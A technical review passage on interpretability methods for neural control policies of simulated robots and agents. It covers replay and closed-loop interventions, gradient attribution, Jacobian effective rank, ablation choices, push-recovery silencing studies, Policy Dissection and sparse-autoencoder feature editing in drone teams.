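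Researchers who study human balance use the same logic. In *Identification of the Unstable Human Postural Control System*, Hwang, Agada and colleagues (2016) applied two mechanical and two sensory disturbances at once to standing people, so that they could identify the body's mechanics and the neural feedback separately. *Identifying human postural dynamics and control from unperturbed balance* notes that researchers have traditionally considered such disturbances necessary, but it tries to identify both parts without them. There is little reason to avoid disturbances when studying simulated agents. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), for instance, adds a small random shift to every action and measures the effect on total reward. This can identify which actions affect reward, but not which units produce those actions.

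Disturbances can also reveal which variable the agent controls. Kennaway recommends looking for a variable that barely moves when a disturbance should move it, and then for something else that changes to oppose the disturbance. The disturbance has to be slow enough for the controller to counteract. In the wind example, a disturbance of sin 20t moves the body slightly more than it would without the unit, so x would not appear to be controlled. The correlation between h and the wind also changes from −1 to +1.

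Next, the experimenter replays the recorded observations to the network and changes one unit's activation. The unit's direct effect is the difference between the new action and the recorded one. For a last-layer unit, this equals the change in activation multiplied by the output weight. If the previous action is an input, it should keep its recorded value, because otherwise the change re-enters the network one step later.

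In animals, replay alone can alter neural activity. *Two-photon calcium imaging during fictive navigation in virtual environments* describes zebrafish that first steered through a virtual scene and then saw the same scene replayed. One neuron responded identically both times, but others didn't, and the fish swam differently during the replay. Replay alone doesn't alter activity in a policy with fixed weights if the experimenter also restores its recurrent state, so any difference must come from the experimenter's edit.

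Finally, the experimenter makes the same change with the body connected and measures the total effect. In the simplest case, feedback changes only the size of the effect. *A theory of how active behavior stabilises neural activity* (Buckley and Toyoizumi, 2018) models the brain's activity as a quantity that responds to a steady input with gain τ. When movement feeds back with strength w, the gain becomes τ/(1 − wτ). With the paper's values of τ = 1.05 and w = −0.5, feedback reduces the response by about a third. The sign of the response stays the same for any stable loop of this kind.

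Delays can reverse the effect of an intervention. Suppose the experimenter raises h by 0.1 for an instant in the wind example. In the replay, the recorded x doesn't change in response, so h and the push it produces stay 0.1 higher indefinitely. In the closed loop, the extra push moves the body and the unit corrects for it. After 0.31 seconds, h is 0.1 lower than it would have been, and with a little friction the difference eventually disappears.

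The reversal can also be lasting. Suppose another unit passes the deviation x to h, and the experimenter adds 0.1 to its activation. The controller then acts until the altered signal averages zero, which leaves x averaging −0.1. The unit's activation normally has a perfect positive correlation with x, but stimulating the unit moves the body in the negative direction. In Kennaway's example, placing a candle next to a thermostat cools the rest of the room. Something similar may occur in brains. *Antipsychotic drugs selectively decorrelate long-range interactions in deep cortical layers* reports that activity in one type of neuron rose across the upper surface of the cortex when mice began running in open loop, but fell in the rear part when they did so in closed loop.

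The direct effect is more useful for working out what the network computes, and the total effect is more useful for predicting the robot's behaviour. Replay is most reliable over the first few steps after an edit, because the recorded observations soon stop matching those the edited network would have received. Fixing the body in place creates a similar problem. If an experimenter held x at 0.1 in the wind example, h would reach about −10 within a second, ten times its normal range.

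In a closed loop, the activity that correlates with behaviour is sometimes also the activity that causes it. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the memory of agents in a navigation task. Agents that started with a blank memory typically took about 250 steps to settle on a solution, while agents given the memory from a solved episode took about 50. When the researchers kept only the directions of activity that a correlation analysis had ranked highest and randomised the rest, the agents still took about 50 steps. A remembered solution may be easier to find by correlation than a tilt or a drift because the agent does not need to suppress it.

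## Finding the units an action depends on: gradients and silencing

The most direct way to find the units a movement depends on is to silence each one with the body connected and observe how the movement changes. This takes many experiments. The Go1 policy has 896 hidden units and 400,960 pairs of them, and each test needs repeated rollouts because a single fall may be due to chance. Researchers therefore often start with gradients, which estimate every unit's effect on an action from one recorded time step, and then silence the most promising units.

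### Gradient times activation

The gradient ∂a/∂h is the rate at which an action a changes when one unit's activation h changes slightly and the other units in its layer stay the same. Training software already computes gradients to adjust the weights, so one backward pass through a trained network gives the gradient of an action with respect to every unit. Multiplying it by the activation gives a score:

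g = h · ∂a/∂h

The score estimates how much the unit adds to the action compared with an activation of zero. If the activation h is 2 and the gradient is 0.3, setting the unit to zero should lower the action by about 0.6. The arbitrary scale of ReLU activations doesn't affect the score, because rescaling a unit multiplies its activation and divides its gradient by the same factor.

In the earlier three-unit example, the gradient-based scores are h₁, h₂ and 0. The unconnected h₃ gets no credit even though its correlation with the action was 1, and h₂ gets some even though its correlation was 0.

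For the last hidden layer, the score is exact because the action is a weighted sum of the units. For earlier layers, the score assumes that the action would keep changing at its present rate as the unit is reduced to zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this assumption fails where the response has levelled off. Suppose a = tanh(3h), which levels off near 1, and h = 1. Setting the unit to zero lowers the action by 0.995, but the score is only 0.03. With a ReLU, the score can miss an effect completely. If a later unit computes ReLU(0.5 − h) and h is 1, the later unit stays off for small changes in h, so the score is zero, but silencing h would raise the later unit's activation to 0.5.

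*AtP* (2024) describes missed effects of this kind in language models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared gradient scores with measured effects, also in a language model, and found an R² of only 0.27. The scores were about twice as large as the true effects. Gradient scores may be more accurate for walking policies, which are much smaller. An investigator can check this by silencing a few dozen units during replay and comparing the measured effects with the units' gradient scores.

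The score compares a unit's output with zero, so a unit that always outputs 5 can have a large score although it adds only a constant to the action. To estimate what a unit contributes to changes in the action, the investigator can replace h in the formula with h minus its average. Such choices affect the ranking. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

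Gradients can also rank an agent's inputs. *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills* (2023) ranks nine kinds of feedback this way to choose which ones a legged robot should receive when it learns a skill. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined saliency maps, which mark the parts of a video-game screen that influence an agent's choice. They found that researchers often drew subjective conclusions from these maps that no observation could refute, and they recommend using the maps as exploratory tools. The same caution applies to gradient scores for hidden units, because each score estimates only a direct effect at one time step.

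### The policy Jacobian and its effective rank

Gradients can describe a whole policy as well as single units. The policy Jacobian J contains the derivative of every mean action with respect to every observation. For the Go1 it has 12 rows and 48 columns, and one entry might give the change in the left knee's target for a small change in the trunk's turning rate. Each unit in the last hidden layer adds one term to the matrix:

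J = Σᵢ wᵢ (∂hᵢ/∂o)

Here wᵢ is the column of the unit's 12 output weights, and ∂hᵢ/∂o is the row of its 48 partial derivatives with respect to the observation. A single unit can move the joints only in one fixed proportion, so a varied response requires several units with different inputs and outputs.

The singular values of J measure how strongly the actions respond to changes along a set of independent directions in the observation. Effective rank measures how many of these directions have a substantial share in the response. Dividing each singular value by the sum of them all gives its share pᵢ, and

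erank(J) = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If four singular values are equal, each share is 0.25, the sum is ln 4, and the effective rank is 4. If the shares are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the sum is 0.030 + 0.138 = 0.168, and the effective rank is about 1.18. The ordinary rank, which counts every singular value above zero, is 4 in both cases. Multiplying J by ten doesn't change the shares, so effective rank measures how varied a response is, not how strong.

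Tommaselli and colleagues calculated this rank for policies that control Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, on flat ground in simulation. They compared an MLP, the plain feedforward network common in legged robots, with SimBa, a design that rescales the observations and the activity inside the network and adds shortcuts that carry activity past some layers. They trained three sizes of each design with five seeds per size, for 15 policies per design.

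They then separated moments when at most one foot was on the ground ("swing-dominant") from moments when at least three were ("stance-dominant"). For each group, they averaged the Jacobians of 64 randomly chosen states and computed the effective rank of the average. They repeated this for 1,000 random draws and took the median rank.

| Measure | MLP | SimBa |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank over all states | 9.85 | 9.77 |
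| Swing rank minus stance rank | 0.11 | 1.36 |
| The same difference, well after a reset and with low tracking error | 0.19 | 1.24 |
| The same difference, with observations in raw units | −0.08 | 0.30 |

The global ranks were nearly equal, but every SimBa policy had a larger swing-minus-stance difference than every MLP. An MLP and a SimBa network with similar numbers of weights differed by about as much (0.14 against 1.32). Tommaselli and colleagues suggest that SimBa policies have the capacity for a distinct response for each phase.

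The difference between the designs was no longer significant when the observations were left in raw units (p = 0.23, last row of the table), which limits what we can conclude from it. Effective rank depends on the units of the observation. For example, expressing angles in degrees instead of radians divides the corresponding columns of J by 57. Tommaselli and colleagues rescaled each observation by its typical variation, which is sensible because it compares changes of realistic size.

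Averaging the Jacobians before computing the rank also affects the result. If a hip responds to the same tilt one way in half of the states and the opposite way in the other half, the average shows no response. A lower stance rank could therefore come from simpler responses or from responses that cancel. The stance group includes standing still, so part of the difference may be between standing and moving. Each policy also supplied its own states, so running all 30 policies on the same observations would show how much of the gap comes from the networks rather than the states.

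A large phase difference isn't always a good sign. When Tommaselli and colleagues doubled the number of training passes over each batch of data, the phase difference in the largest MLP rose from 0.03 to 1.24 after 1,000 training iterations. The new value is close to those for healthy SimBa policies, but the reward for a well-timed trot fell from 8.45 to 7.35.

### Does a higher rank make a robot smoother?

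Tommaselli and colleagues also compared global rank with jitter, the share of joint-movement energy above 10 Hz. Across ten policies in the simulator they used to prepare for the physical robot, the rank correlation was −0.65 (p = 0.04), so policies with a higher effective rank tended to move more smoothly.

The ten policies were five MLPs and five SimBa networks. The correlation was −0.10 among the MLPs and +0.40 among the SimBa networks. Five policies are too few to establish either value, but there is no sign that raising the rank within a design makes the robot move more smoothly. Tommaselli and colleagues draw the same conclusion.

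The difference between the designs is enough to produce the pooled correlation. Every SimBa network had a higher rank (7.7 to 8.5) than every MLP (5.7 to 7.3). If every SimBa network were also smoother than every MLP, and rank had no relation to jitter within either design, the expected correlation would be −0.76. The ranks in this comparison came from training logs that used rescaled observations for SimBa and raw ones for the MLPs, so part of the gap in rank may come from this difference in scaling.

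The MLPs had 2.23 times as much jitter as the SimBa policies on average, but only 1.43 times as much when the smallest MLP was left out. On the physical Spot, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The overall size of J might predict jitter better than its rank, because a policy that responds ten times as strongly to sensor noise will probably shake more.

### Choosing a replacement value

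An experimenter silences a unit by replacing its activation, usually with zero, the unit's average over a recording (mean ablation), or its activation at another, randomly chosen moment (resample ablation).

Zero is the simplest replacement value, but it often has no special meaning. If a unit's activation stays between 9 and 11, zero gives the later layers an input they never received in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral, and repeats its main experiments with the mean as a check. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that mean and resample ablation delete information that varies across a recording but preserve what is constant. For the unit above, the later layers would still receive the baseline of 10 and lose only the variation around it.

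The mean can be an unnatural value too. If a unit is at 0 during stance and 2 during swing, for equal lengths of time, its mean is 1, a value it never takes. A later unit that switches on only when this activation exceeds 1 would stay off throughout mean ablation, but would be on half the time under resampling. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that mean ablation averages the activation, whereas resampling averages the effects. In image-recognition networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting units to zero did less damage than setting them to their mean, perhaps because ReLU units are often at zero anyway.

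An intervention can set each unit to a value it naturally takes and still produce a combination that never naturally occurs. Suppose two units have activations cos θ and sin θ, where θ is the phase of the gait, so that their joint activity moves around a circle of radius 1. Fixing both units at their means puts the activity at the centre of the circle, which it never naturally reaches. Resampling only the second unit can combine cos 0° = 1 with sin 90° = 1, a point 1.41 from the centre. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swapping single coordinates will eventually produce such unnatural combinations unless the natural activity fills a box whose sides line up with the units' axes.

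Some of these departures are harmless because they lie in directions that have no effect on the next layer. Others can make a wrong explanation look right. Grant and colleagues describe a small network that separates class A from class B. An experimenter takes the activity for a B input and adds the average difference in activity between the classes. The network then outputs A, which seems to confirm that this difference encodes the class. But for one of the two B inputs, the output depends entirely on a unit that is inactive for every natural input of either class.

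An edit can also have no visible effect in one context and change the behaviour in another. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the edit in different contexts. For a walking robot, these would include uneven ground, other speeds and pushes. Grant and colleagues also recommend reporting how far the edited activity lies from natural activity, and suggest checking whether the edit switches on ReLU units that are normally off.

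### Silencing as a dose

A replacement value can do much more than remove a signal. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured this in language models that judged whether statements were true. They used pairs of statements that differed only in the fact that made one true and the other false. The same arithmetic works for a robot that someone pushes from the left or from the right. Let m be the midpoint between a unit's activations after the two pushes. Let Δ be its activation after the other push minus its activation after the present one. Replacing the activation with v then amounts to a dose of

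λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, 0 sets its activation halfway between its values for the two pushes, and −1 gives it the activation that belongs to the other push. Suppose the activation is 2.2 after a push from the left and 1.8 after a push from the right. For a push from the left, the midpoint m is 2 and the difference Δ is −0.4, so setting the unit to zero is a dose of −10, which produces a signal for the wrong push ten times stronger than normal. Mean ablation would be neutral, with a dose of 0, if the average activation over the recording were 2, but an average of 2.3 gives a dose of +1.5, which exaggerates the correct signal.

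In the language models, mean ablation was neutral on average, but the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1 for some pairs. Resampling from the same kinds of statements was equivalent to choosing at random, with equal odds, between no change and a full reversal.

Ahmad and colleagues also offer an explanation for why, when researchers silence one component of a network, other components often appear to take over its job. They found that many of these components already worked against the network's answer in the intact model, in proportion to the signal from the component under study. Silencing that component weakened this opposing effect, which made the others look as if they were compensating. The change was nearly linear for doses between −1 and 1. The main evidence comes from one true-or-false task, and it doesn't rule out that some components switch on only after damage.

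Setting a unit to several values within its natural range would show whether the agent's action changes gradually or switches suddenly. Hawes and Nolan did something similar in their track-running agent, silencing groups of eight units in some runs and multiplying the groups' output by 0.30 or 2.25 in others. Scaling preserves the timing of a unit's activity, whereas a fixed value removes it.

### A robot that recovers from a shove

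In *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024) used gradients and silencing to study how a simulated ANYmal keeps its balance. The observation passes through two layers of 512 and 256 units into an LSTM of 128 units. Each LSTM unit carries its cell state and hidden state to the next time step. The output layer receives only the hidden states and computes each of the 12 motor torques as a weighted sum of them.

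They trained policies under four regimes, then pushed each robot sideways for 80 milliseconds while it walked forward on flat ground. The strongest push was 3.5 times the robot's weight, enough to give a free body a sideways speed of about 2.7 metres per second. The table gives the recovery rates for this push, averaged over pushes at different moments of the stride.

| Training regime | Recovery rate |
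|---|---|
| Flat ground | 0% |
| Flat ground with random pushes | 0% |
| Slopes, rough ground and stairs | 3.6% |
| Slopes, rough ground and stairs, with random pushes | 54.1% |

The robot with the last kind of training recovered by swinging its right hind leg far out to the side, with the hip reaching about 150 degrees. The robot that had trained on terrain without pushes made a similar movement but stopped at about 100 degrees and fell.

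Rush and colleagues think the policy learned this recovery from the terrain, because the pushes in training never exceeded 0.24 times body weight in any one direction. But those pushes lasted a second on average, and a sideways push of that length at full strength delivers nearly as much momentum as the 80-millisecond test push (0.24 against 0.28 body-weight seconds). The policy may therefore have learned more from the training pushes than the comparison of forces suggests. Rush and colleagues describe one policy per regime, so other seeds might give different rates.

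The most robust policy recovered in 98% of trials when the push came as the left front and right hind feet landed, but in only 5% when it came 200 milliseconds (about half a stride) later. The silencing experiments all used the first timing, for which Rush and colleagues report a 100% recovery rate with the intact network.

### Pushing the recurrent state

Before silencing any units, Rush and colleagues disturbed the recurrent state directly while the robot walked at 2 metres per second. They first changed the state along the first principal component at a moment when this direction lay along the activity's path. This moved the activity forwards or backwards in its cycle, and the shift persisted. The effect died away if they made the same change when it pointed across the path. A change along the fourth component had little effect. The robot kept walking in all three trials.

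This is how a stable cycle should behave. On flat ground, the robot has no cue about where in its stride it should be, so a shift in timing can last, whereas a departure from the cycle's path dies out. The lasting shift is also evidence that the recurrent state influences the legs' timing. If the recurrent state only followed the legs, it would have returned to their rhythm with no change in timing. But there was only one trial of each kind, and the body stayed connected, so the experiment doesn't show that the network can produce a cycle on its own.

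When Rush and colleagues fixed all the recurrent units at their average values, the robot still walked, though more slowly, at 1.6 metres per second. Sensory signals could still pass through the LSTM within each time step, which was enough to keep the legs moving in a rhythm. The LSTM's memory therefore influences the timing of the stride but is not necessary for walking.

### Removing the senses

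Rush and colleagues then fixed one sensory signal at a time and repeated the push.

| Signal held fixed | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Sideways velocity | 0% |
| Joint angles | 0% |
| Roll rate (speed of tipping sideways) | 12% |
| Roll angle | 55% |
| Depth measurements | 60% |
| Commanded forward velocity | 68% |
| Vertical velocity | 75% |
| Forward velocity | 78% |
| Joint velocities | 79% |
| Pitch rate, pitch angle or turning rate | 98–100% |

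To recover, the policy needs to detect the sideways motion and the positions of its legs. The gradient scores for the right hind hip fit this result. Sideways velocity contributed strongly to the first burst of torque, and the roll angle contributed later.

Some rows show the problem with replacement values. Rush and colleagues describe the values as averages but list zero for the velocities. Zero is close to the average sideways velocity in straight walking, but it is far from the average forward velocity at 2 metres per second, and it falsely indicates that the robot is standing still. In ordinary walking, setting the measured forward velocity to zero made the robot speed up until it fell. Setting the commanded forward velocity to zero made it stop, because zero is a command to stand. Neither experiment shows how the policy behaves when it lacks the information.

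### Four units from gradients, seven from random sampling

Rush and colleagues looked for the recurrent units behind the leg swing by computing gradient times activation for the torque at the right hind hip. They compared each unit's score after the push with its score in undisturbed walking. Among the LSTM's output hidden states, units 13, 56, 101 and 108 changed most. Fixing these four at their averages over the gait cycle reduced recovery from 100% to 42%. Fixing units in order of their scores also did more damage than fixing them in random order.

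Gradients should work well here because the torque is a weighted sum of these hidden states, which makes the score exact. They worked less well for the memory entering the LSTM from the previous time step. Silencing incoming cell states chosen by score was only slightly more damaging than silencing randomly chosen ones, and for the incoming hidden states it was less damaging than random silencing.

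Rush and colleagues therefore sampled the incoming cell states at random. They ran 400 trials, each with a different random set of eight units fixed at their averages. They then added eight more units to each set and repeated the push, until all 128 units were fixed. For each unit, they calculated how often the robot recovered in the trials where that unit was fixed. Each unit was fixed in only about 25 of the first 400 trials, so its first estimate is rough, but the later rounds add more data.

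Fixing just seven units (6, 13, 18, 54, 60, 73 and 94) reduced recovery to 3%. Fixing random sets of units had nearly as large an effect only when the sets included almost all 128. The gradient scores for the cell states had identified only two of the seven.

The comparison between the two methods is uneven because the four units and the seven units are at different points in the LSTM, and the sets differ in size. The gradient search was for units that drive one hip, while the random search was for units whose loss makes the robot fall. Rush and colleagues suggest that the other five units don't drive this hip but still matter for balance. A cell state can also store information that affects the torques only several steps later, and a gradient for the present action doesn't capture that effect. Unit 13 is on both lists, and an LSTM computes each hidden state from the cell state with the same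 number, so the two searches may have found part of the same pathway.

### What the seven units are necessary for

The test of the seven units used new trials, so luck in the random search doesn't explain their effect. But it shows only that one network depends on them to recover from one push, with a particular strength, side and moment in the stride. A push from the other side would probably require the left hind leg and might depend on other units. Experimenters could test this by choosing units using some pushes and testing them on others, as they test a probe on held-out episodes.

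Since units don't match across seeds, testing new seeds would mean repeating Rush and colleagues' whole search in each network. If the search found a small critical set of units in nine out of ten networks, that would support a general claim about how such agents recover, even if the sets had no unit numbers in common.

The timing of the silencing also matters. Rush and colleagues fixed the units from the start of each trial, so the robot was already walking with a damaged network when the push came. If the damage changed its speed or posture, that change may have made the push harder to survive. Fixing the units only from the moment of the push would rule out this explanation. Comparing the seven units with other sets of seven whose replacement moves the activity equally far from its normal path would help show whether the effect arises because these units vary more than most.

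### Units that matter only in combination

Silencing all seven units together doesn't show what each contributes. Some may be backups for others, so that the robot tolerates the loss of any three. This would fit the results for random sets, which rarely contain all seven. Even when 100 of the 128 units are fixed, only about 17% of random sets would include all seven.

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) studied interactions within a 19-unit network that played the video game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had produced the network, which scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. Cutting unit 0's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection, yet removing unit 0 entirely, with all 11 of its connections, had almost no effect.

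Unit 0 stood for "no action" and had an inhibitory connection to itself. Cutting that connection let an input from another unit drive unit 0 so strongly that the agent froze. Cutting the input as well restored the agent's play. Cutting only the input had no effect, so testing connections one at a time did not reveal the input's role.

To account for combinations of parts, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Their method in effect starts with a fully silenced network, restores its parts one by one in a random order, and records how much each restoration changes the score. A part's Shapley value is its average change over many orders.

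A made-up example with two connections, an input and a self-connection, shows the difference. Suppose the agent scores 20 when only the self-connection is cut, and 100 when only the input is cut, both are cut or both are intact. Single cuts then give the self-connection an importance of 80 and the input an importance of 0. Restoring the self-connection raises the score by 80 when the input is present and by 0 when it is absent, so its Shapley value is the average, 40. Restoring the input lowers the score by 80 when the self-connection is absent and changes nothing when it is present, so its Shapley value is −40. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the same pattern of signs in their network.

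N parts have 2ᴺ combinations, so large networks require sampling. Fakhar and Hilgetag used 1,000 random orders. Rush and colleagues' random sets grow eight cell states at a time, which makes each series a random order in blocks of eight, so their data could give approximate Shapley values for all 128 cell states. The seven critical units have only 128 combinations. Testing each combination with 100 pushes would take 12,800 rollouts, or four batches on a simulator that runs 4,096 robots at once.

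## Driving units to evoke a behaviour

Stimulating a unit tests whether its activity is enough to produce a behaviour when the agent would otherwise be doing something else, whereas silencing tests whether the behaviour needs that unit. The effect of stimulation can depend on what the body is doing and on how strongly the experimenter drives the unit.

Driving a unit can lift a leg even if silencing it changes nothing, because another unit can also lift the leg. A unit can also be necessary for lifting the leg without being sufficient. Suppose two units take only the values 0 and 1, and a leg lifts whenever the action a = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5) is above zero. Both units must be active to lift the leg, so silencing either one keeps it down. Driving h₁ to 1 lifts the leg only if h₂ is already active, perhaps because the opposite foot is on the ground. Driving h₁ to 2, a value it never takes naturally,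 lifts the leg in any state. An experimenter who tried only 2 would wrongly conclude that the unit's normal activity is sufficient.

### Policy Dissection

Electrically stimulating different parts of a primate's motor cortex evokes different movements. In *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2022) set out to map trained agents in a similar way, listing which units to drive to evoke each movement.

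They first run the agent for five episodes and record every hidden unit along with kinematic attributes such as speed and yaw rate (the rate of turning). They then cut each recording x into overlapping windows and measure the strength of each rhythm in each window:

X(d, ω) = Σₜ xₜ W(t − d) e^(−iωt), S(d, ω) = |X(d, ω)|²

Here W is a Blackman window, which fades the data out towards its edges, d is the centre of the window, and ω is the frequency. The window is 64 time steps long and moves forward 16 steps at a time. The result S is a spectrogram, a grid of power by time and frequency.

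For each attribute s, they choose the unit m whose spectrogram differs least from the attribute's, on average over the N = 5 episodes:

D(h, s) = √( Σ_d Σ_ω [S_h(d, ω) − S_s(d, ω)]² ), m = argmin_h (1/N) Σ D(h, s)

Spectrograms discard phase, so they can't show whether raising the unit should raise or lower the attribute. To set the sign, Li and colleagues find the attribute's strongest frequency, take the phase difference between unit and attribute there, and average it over all windows and episodes. From this average p they compute

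ρ = 1 − 2|p|/π, v = cρ

where ρ is 1 for signals in step and −1 for signals half a cycle apart. To evoke the behaviour, they hold the unit's output at v. They usually chose the strength c by trying several values and watching what the agent did.

Ignoring phase when choosing the unit makes it possible to find one that correlation would miss. In the earlier wind example, the unit that steadied the body had zero correlation with the body's deviation, but both followed the rhythm of the wind, so comparing their rhythms could match them. The sign rule would still fail, because the two signals are a quarter of a cycle apart, which makes ρ and therefore v zero.

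The printed formulas have other weaknesses. They don't rescale the signals, so the size of a unit's activity affects the match. If an attribute has a power of 1 at the stride frequency, a unit with the same rhythm but twice the amplitude has a power of 4, and D = 3. A unit that never varies has D = 1, so it is ranked as the closer match. Averaging phases can also reverse the sign of ρ. Phase differences of 170° and −170° both mean that the signals are nearly opposite, but their average is 0°, which gives ρ = 1. The conference version by Li and colleagues measures phase at the frequency where the two spectrograms differ most, which is harder to justify than using the attribute's strongest frequency.

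In a walking robot, most units that receive joint signals share the stride's rhythm, so many may match an attribute about equally well. The window is also short, lasting 1.28 seconds at 50 time steps per second, so rhythms less than about 2 cycles per second apart blur together.

### Cars, a quadruped and a backflip

In the main experiment, agents learned to drive simulated cars by reinforcement learning on 50 maps with light traffic and no obstacles. Li and colleagues tested them on 20 new maps with three times as many cars, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. Five people with driving licences watched and could either take over the steering and throttle or press keys that drove the units matched to speed and to distance from the side of the road.

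| Driver | Success rate | Collision cost per episode | Steps of human input |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO agent alone | 75% | 3.37 | 0 |
| PPO agent, person takes the wheel | 92% | 0.32 | 30.6 |
| PPO agent, person drives units | 95% | 0.05 | 2.6 |
| SAC agent alone | 75% | 5.75 | 0 |
| SAC agent, person takes the wheel | 90% | 0.42 | 26.5 |
| SAC agent, person drives units | 95% | 0.80 | 2.9 |
| Person alone | 95% | 0.47 | 405.6 |

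Driving units to evoke a behaviour worked about as well as having a person control the car directly. The drop in human input is less impressive than it looks, because it counts only the steps on which a person pressed a key, and a unit can stay active long after that. The agent alone is also a weak baseline for judging the choice of units, because when units were driven, a person still decided when to brake and change lanes.

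People also steered the four-legged Unitree A1 through a simulated forest by driving units matched to yaw rate and speed. Its policy had learned to walk over bumpy ground and had no information about obstacles. The robot travelled 2.6 times as far with steering as without it (16.9 against 6.6 in the simulator's distance units). A policy with a camera, trained in the forest itself, reached 18.6.

The two-legged Cassie robot was trained to move forward. By driving units, people made it crouch, jump, sidestep and do a backflip, but this was a demonstration without success rates. The backflip required driving three units at once, matched to height, pitch and knee force, and Li and colleagues set its duration by hand to stop the robot from flipping repeatedly.

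Li and colleagues ran a fourth test to measure precision, using an ANYmal policy that had learned to follow turning commands. They set the policy's command input to zero and let a feedback controller adjust the yaw unit according to the heading error. The robot tracked its target heading about as accurately as with normal commands but responded slightly more slowly.

### Whether the unit normally does this job

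Li and colleagues show that holding these units at the chosen values changes the movement, and they say this demonstrates causality as well as correlation. But their driving experiment doesn't show that the agent uses the same units when it brakes or turns by itself. It also doesn't show that the spectrograms picked better units than another method would have, because Li and colleagues didn't test random units or units chosen by correlation or gradients.

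This gap is serious for the car, which has only steering, acceleration and braking to control. Almost any unit connected to the steering will therefore turn the wheel one way when set high and the other way when set low. Tuning the strength by eye makes success even more likely. Suppose an experimenter tries ten strengths in each direction, and an arbitrary unit has a 5% chance of producing an acceptable turn at each setting. If the chances are independent, the unit will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. In the heading test, the feedback controller adjusts the strength. It could compensate for a weak effect, and so track well using any unit that reliably turns the robot.

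The stimulus also differs from the activity that led to the unit's selection, because Li and colleagues choose a unit for its rhythm and then hold its activation constant. If the unit is in the last hidden layer, this replaces its normal contribution to the joint commands with a fixed offset. If the robot turns when its hips are offset, we may learn more about how hip offsets affect its movement than about how the policy normally produces a turn.

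As further evidence, they report that the spectrogram of a driving agent's speed unit came to resemble that of the car's speed during training, and that the success rate rose at about the same time. But they chose this unit because it matched best at the end of training, which favours units whose match improved. Tracking the best-matching unit at every stage, or using one set of final episodes to choose units and another to measure their match, would reduce this bias.

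The case that a unit helps produce turns would be stronger if stimulation were combined with evidence from the agent's own behaviour. The unit should become active during natural turns, silencing it should weaken those turns, and driving it no higher than its natural peak should produce a turn.

### Sparse autoencoders

All of this assumes that single units are sensible things to drive. If each unit mixes parts of several quantities, driving one changes them all. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It has more features than the layer has units, and each feature has its own direction in activation space. For an activation vector x,

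f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = b_dec + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

where fᵢ is the activation of feature i, dᵢ its direction, and x̂ the reconstruction of x. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active for each x. The robot's policy stays fixed throughout.

For example, a layer with two units can hold three quantities along directions 120° apart: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second quantity is present, with size 2, the activation x is (−1, 1.73), and both units respond. The dot products of x with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1, and the ReLU sets the negative values to zero, leaving only the second quantity. If the first two quantities are present together, each with size 1, the encoder returns only 0.5 for each. The method therefore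 works best when few quantities are present at once.

Training needs no labels, so an investigator still has to find out what each feature responds to. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* uses a method called MIND, which names features by applying a fixed rule to a list of concepts, such as "the gripper closes next". A feature gets a concept's name if the concept is true at least 90% of the time the feature fires, and if the feature fires on at least 5% of the occasions when the concept is true. The name has to pass the same test on new episodes. Because the 5% threshold is low, a feature named "gripper closes next" can fail to fire for most closures. No features received names when the labels were shuffled, so chance matches don't explain the result.

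### Editing features in a team of drones

In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) applied sparse features to a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The policy flies eight simulated quadrotors around obstacles to their goals, with each drone running its own copy. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer of 30 activations and selected features that correlated with the behaviour they wanted to change, favouring correlations that were consistent across subsets of the data.

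At every time step, each selected feature f was replaced with mf + c. A second, smaller policy chose the gain m and the offset c. It also learned by reinforcement, with a reward for the new behaviour, while the original weights stayed fixed. In one task the drones had to follow a prescribed velocity, and in another two groups of four had to hold a square. Formation error is the average relative error in the six distances between drones in each group. Each result covers 1,000 environments.

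| Edit | Velocity error (m/s) | Flights without collision | Formation error | Flights without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.322 | 99.0% | 0.280 | 99.5% |
| Offsets only | 0.129 | 80.6% | 0.096 | 76.4% |
| Gains and offsets | 0.085 | 98.7% | 0.086 | 98.5% |

Gains alone barely reduced the velocity error (0.318). Using reinforcement learning to train a correction to the rotor commands, with the same information and amount of training, reduced it only to 0.269, and the drones almost never reached their goals. Passing the activations through the autoencoder without editing them left formation flying nearly unchanged, with an error of 0.284, so the improvement came from the edits.

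But much of the new behaviour comes from the second policy, which receives information about the desired velocity or teammates' positions and learns to use the first policy. In a third task, the second policy learned to avoid surveillance cameras, reducing the drones' exposure by about two thirds. The original policy had never encountered cameras, so its features can help produce camera avoidance without representing cameras.

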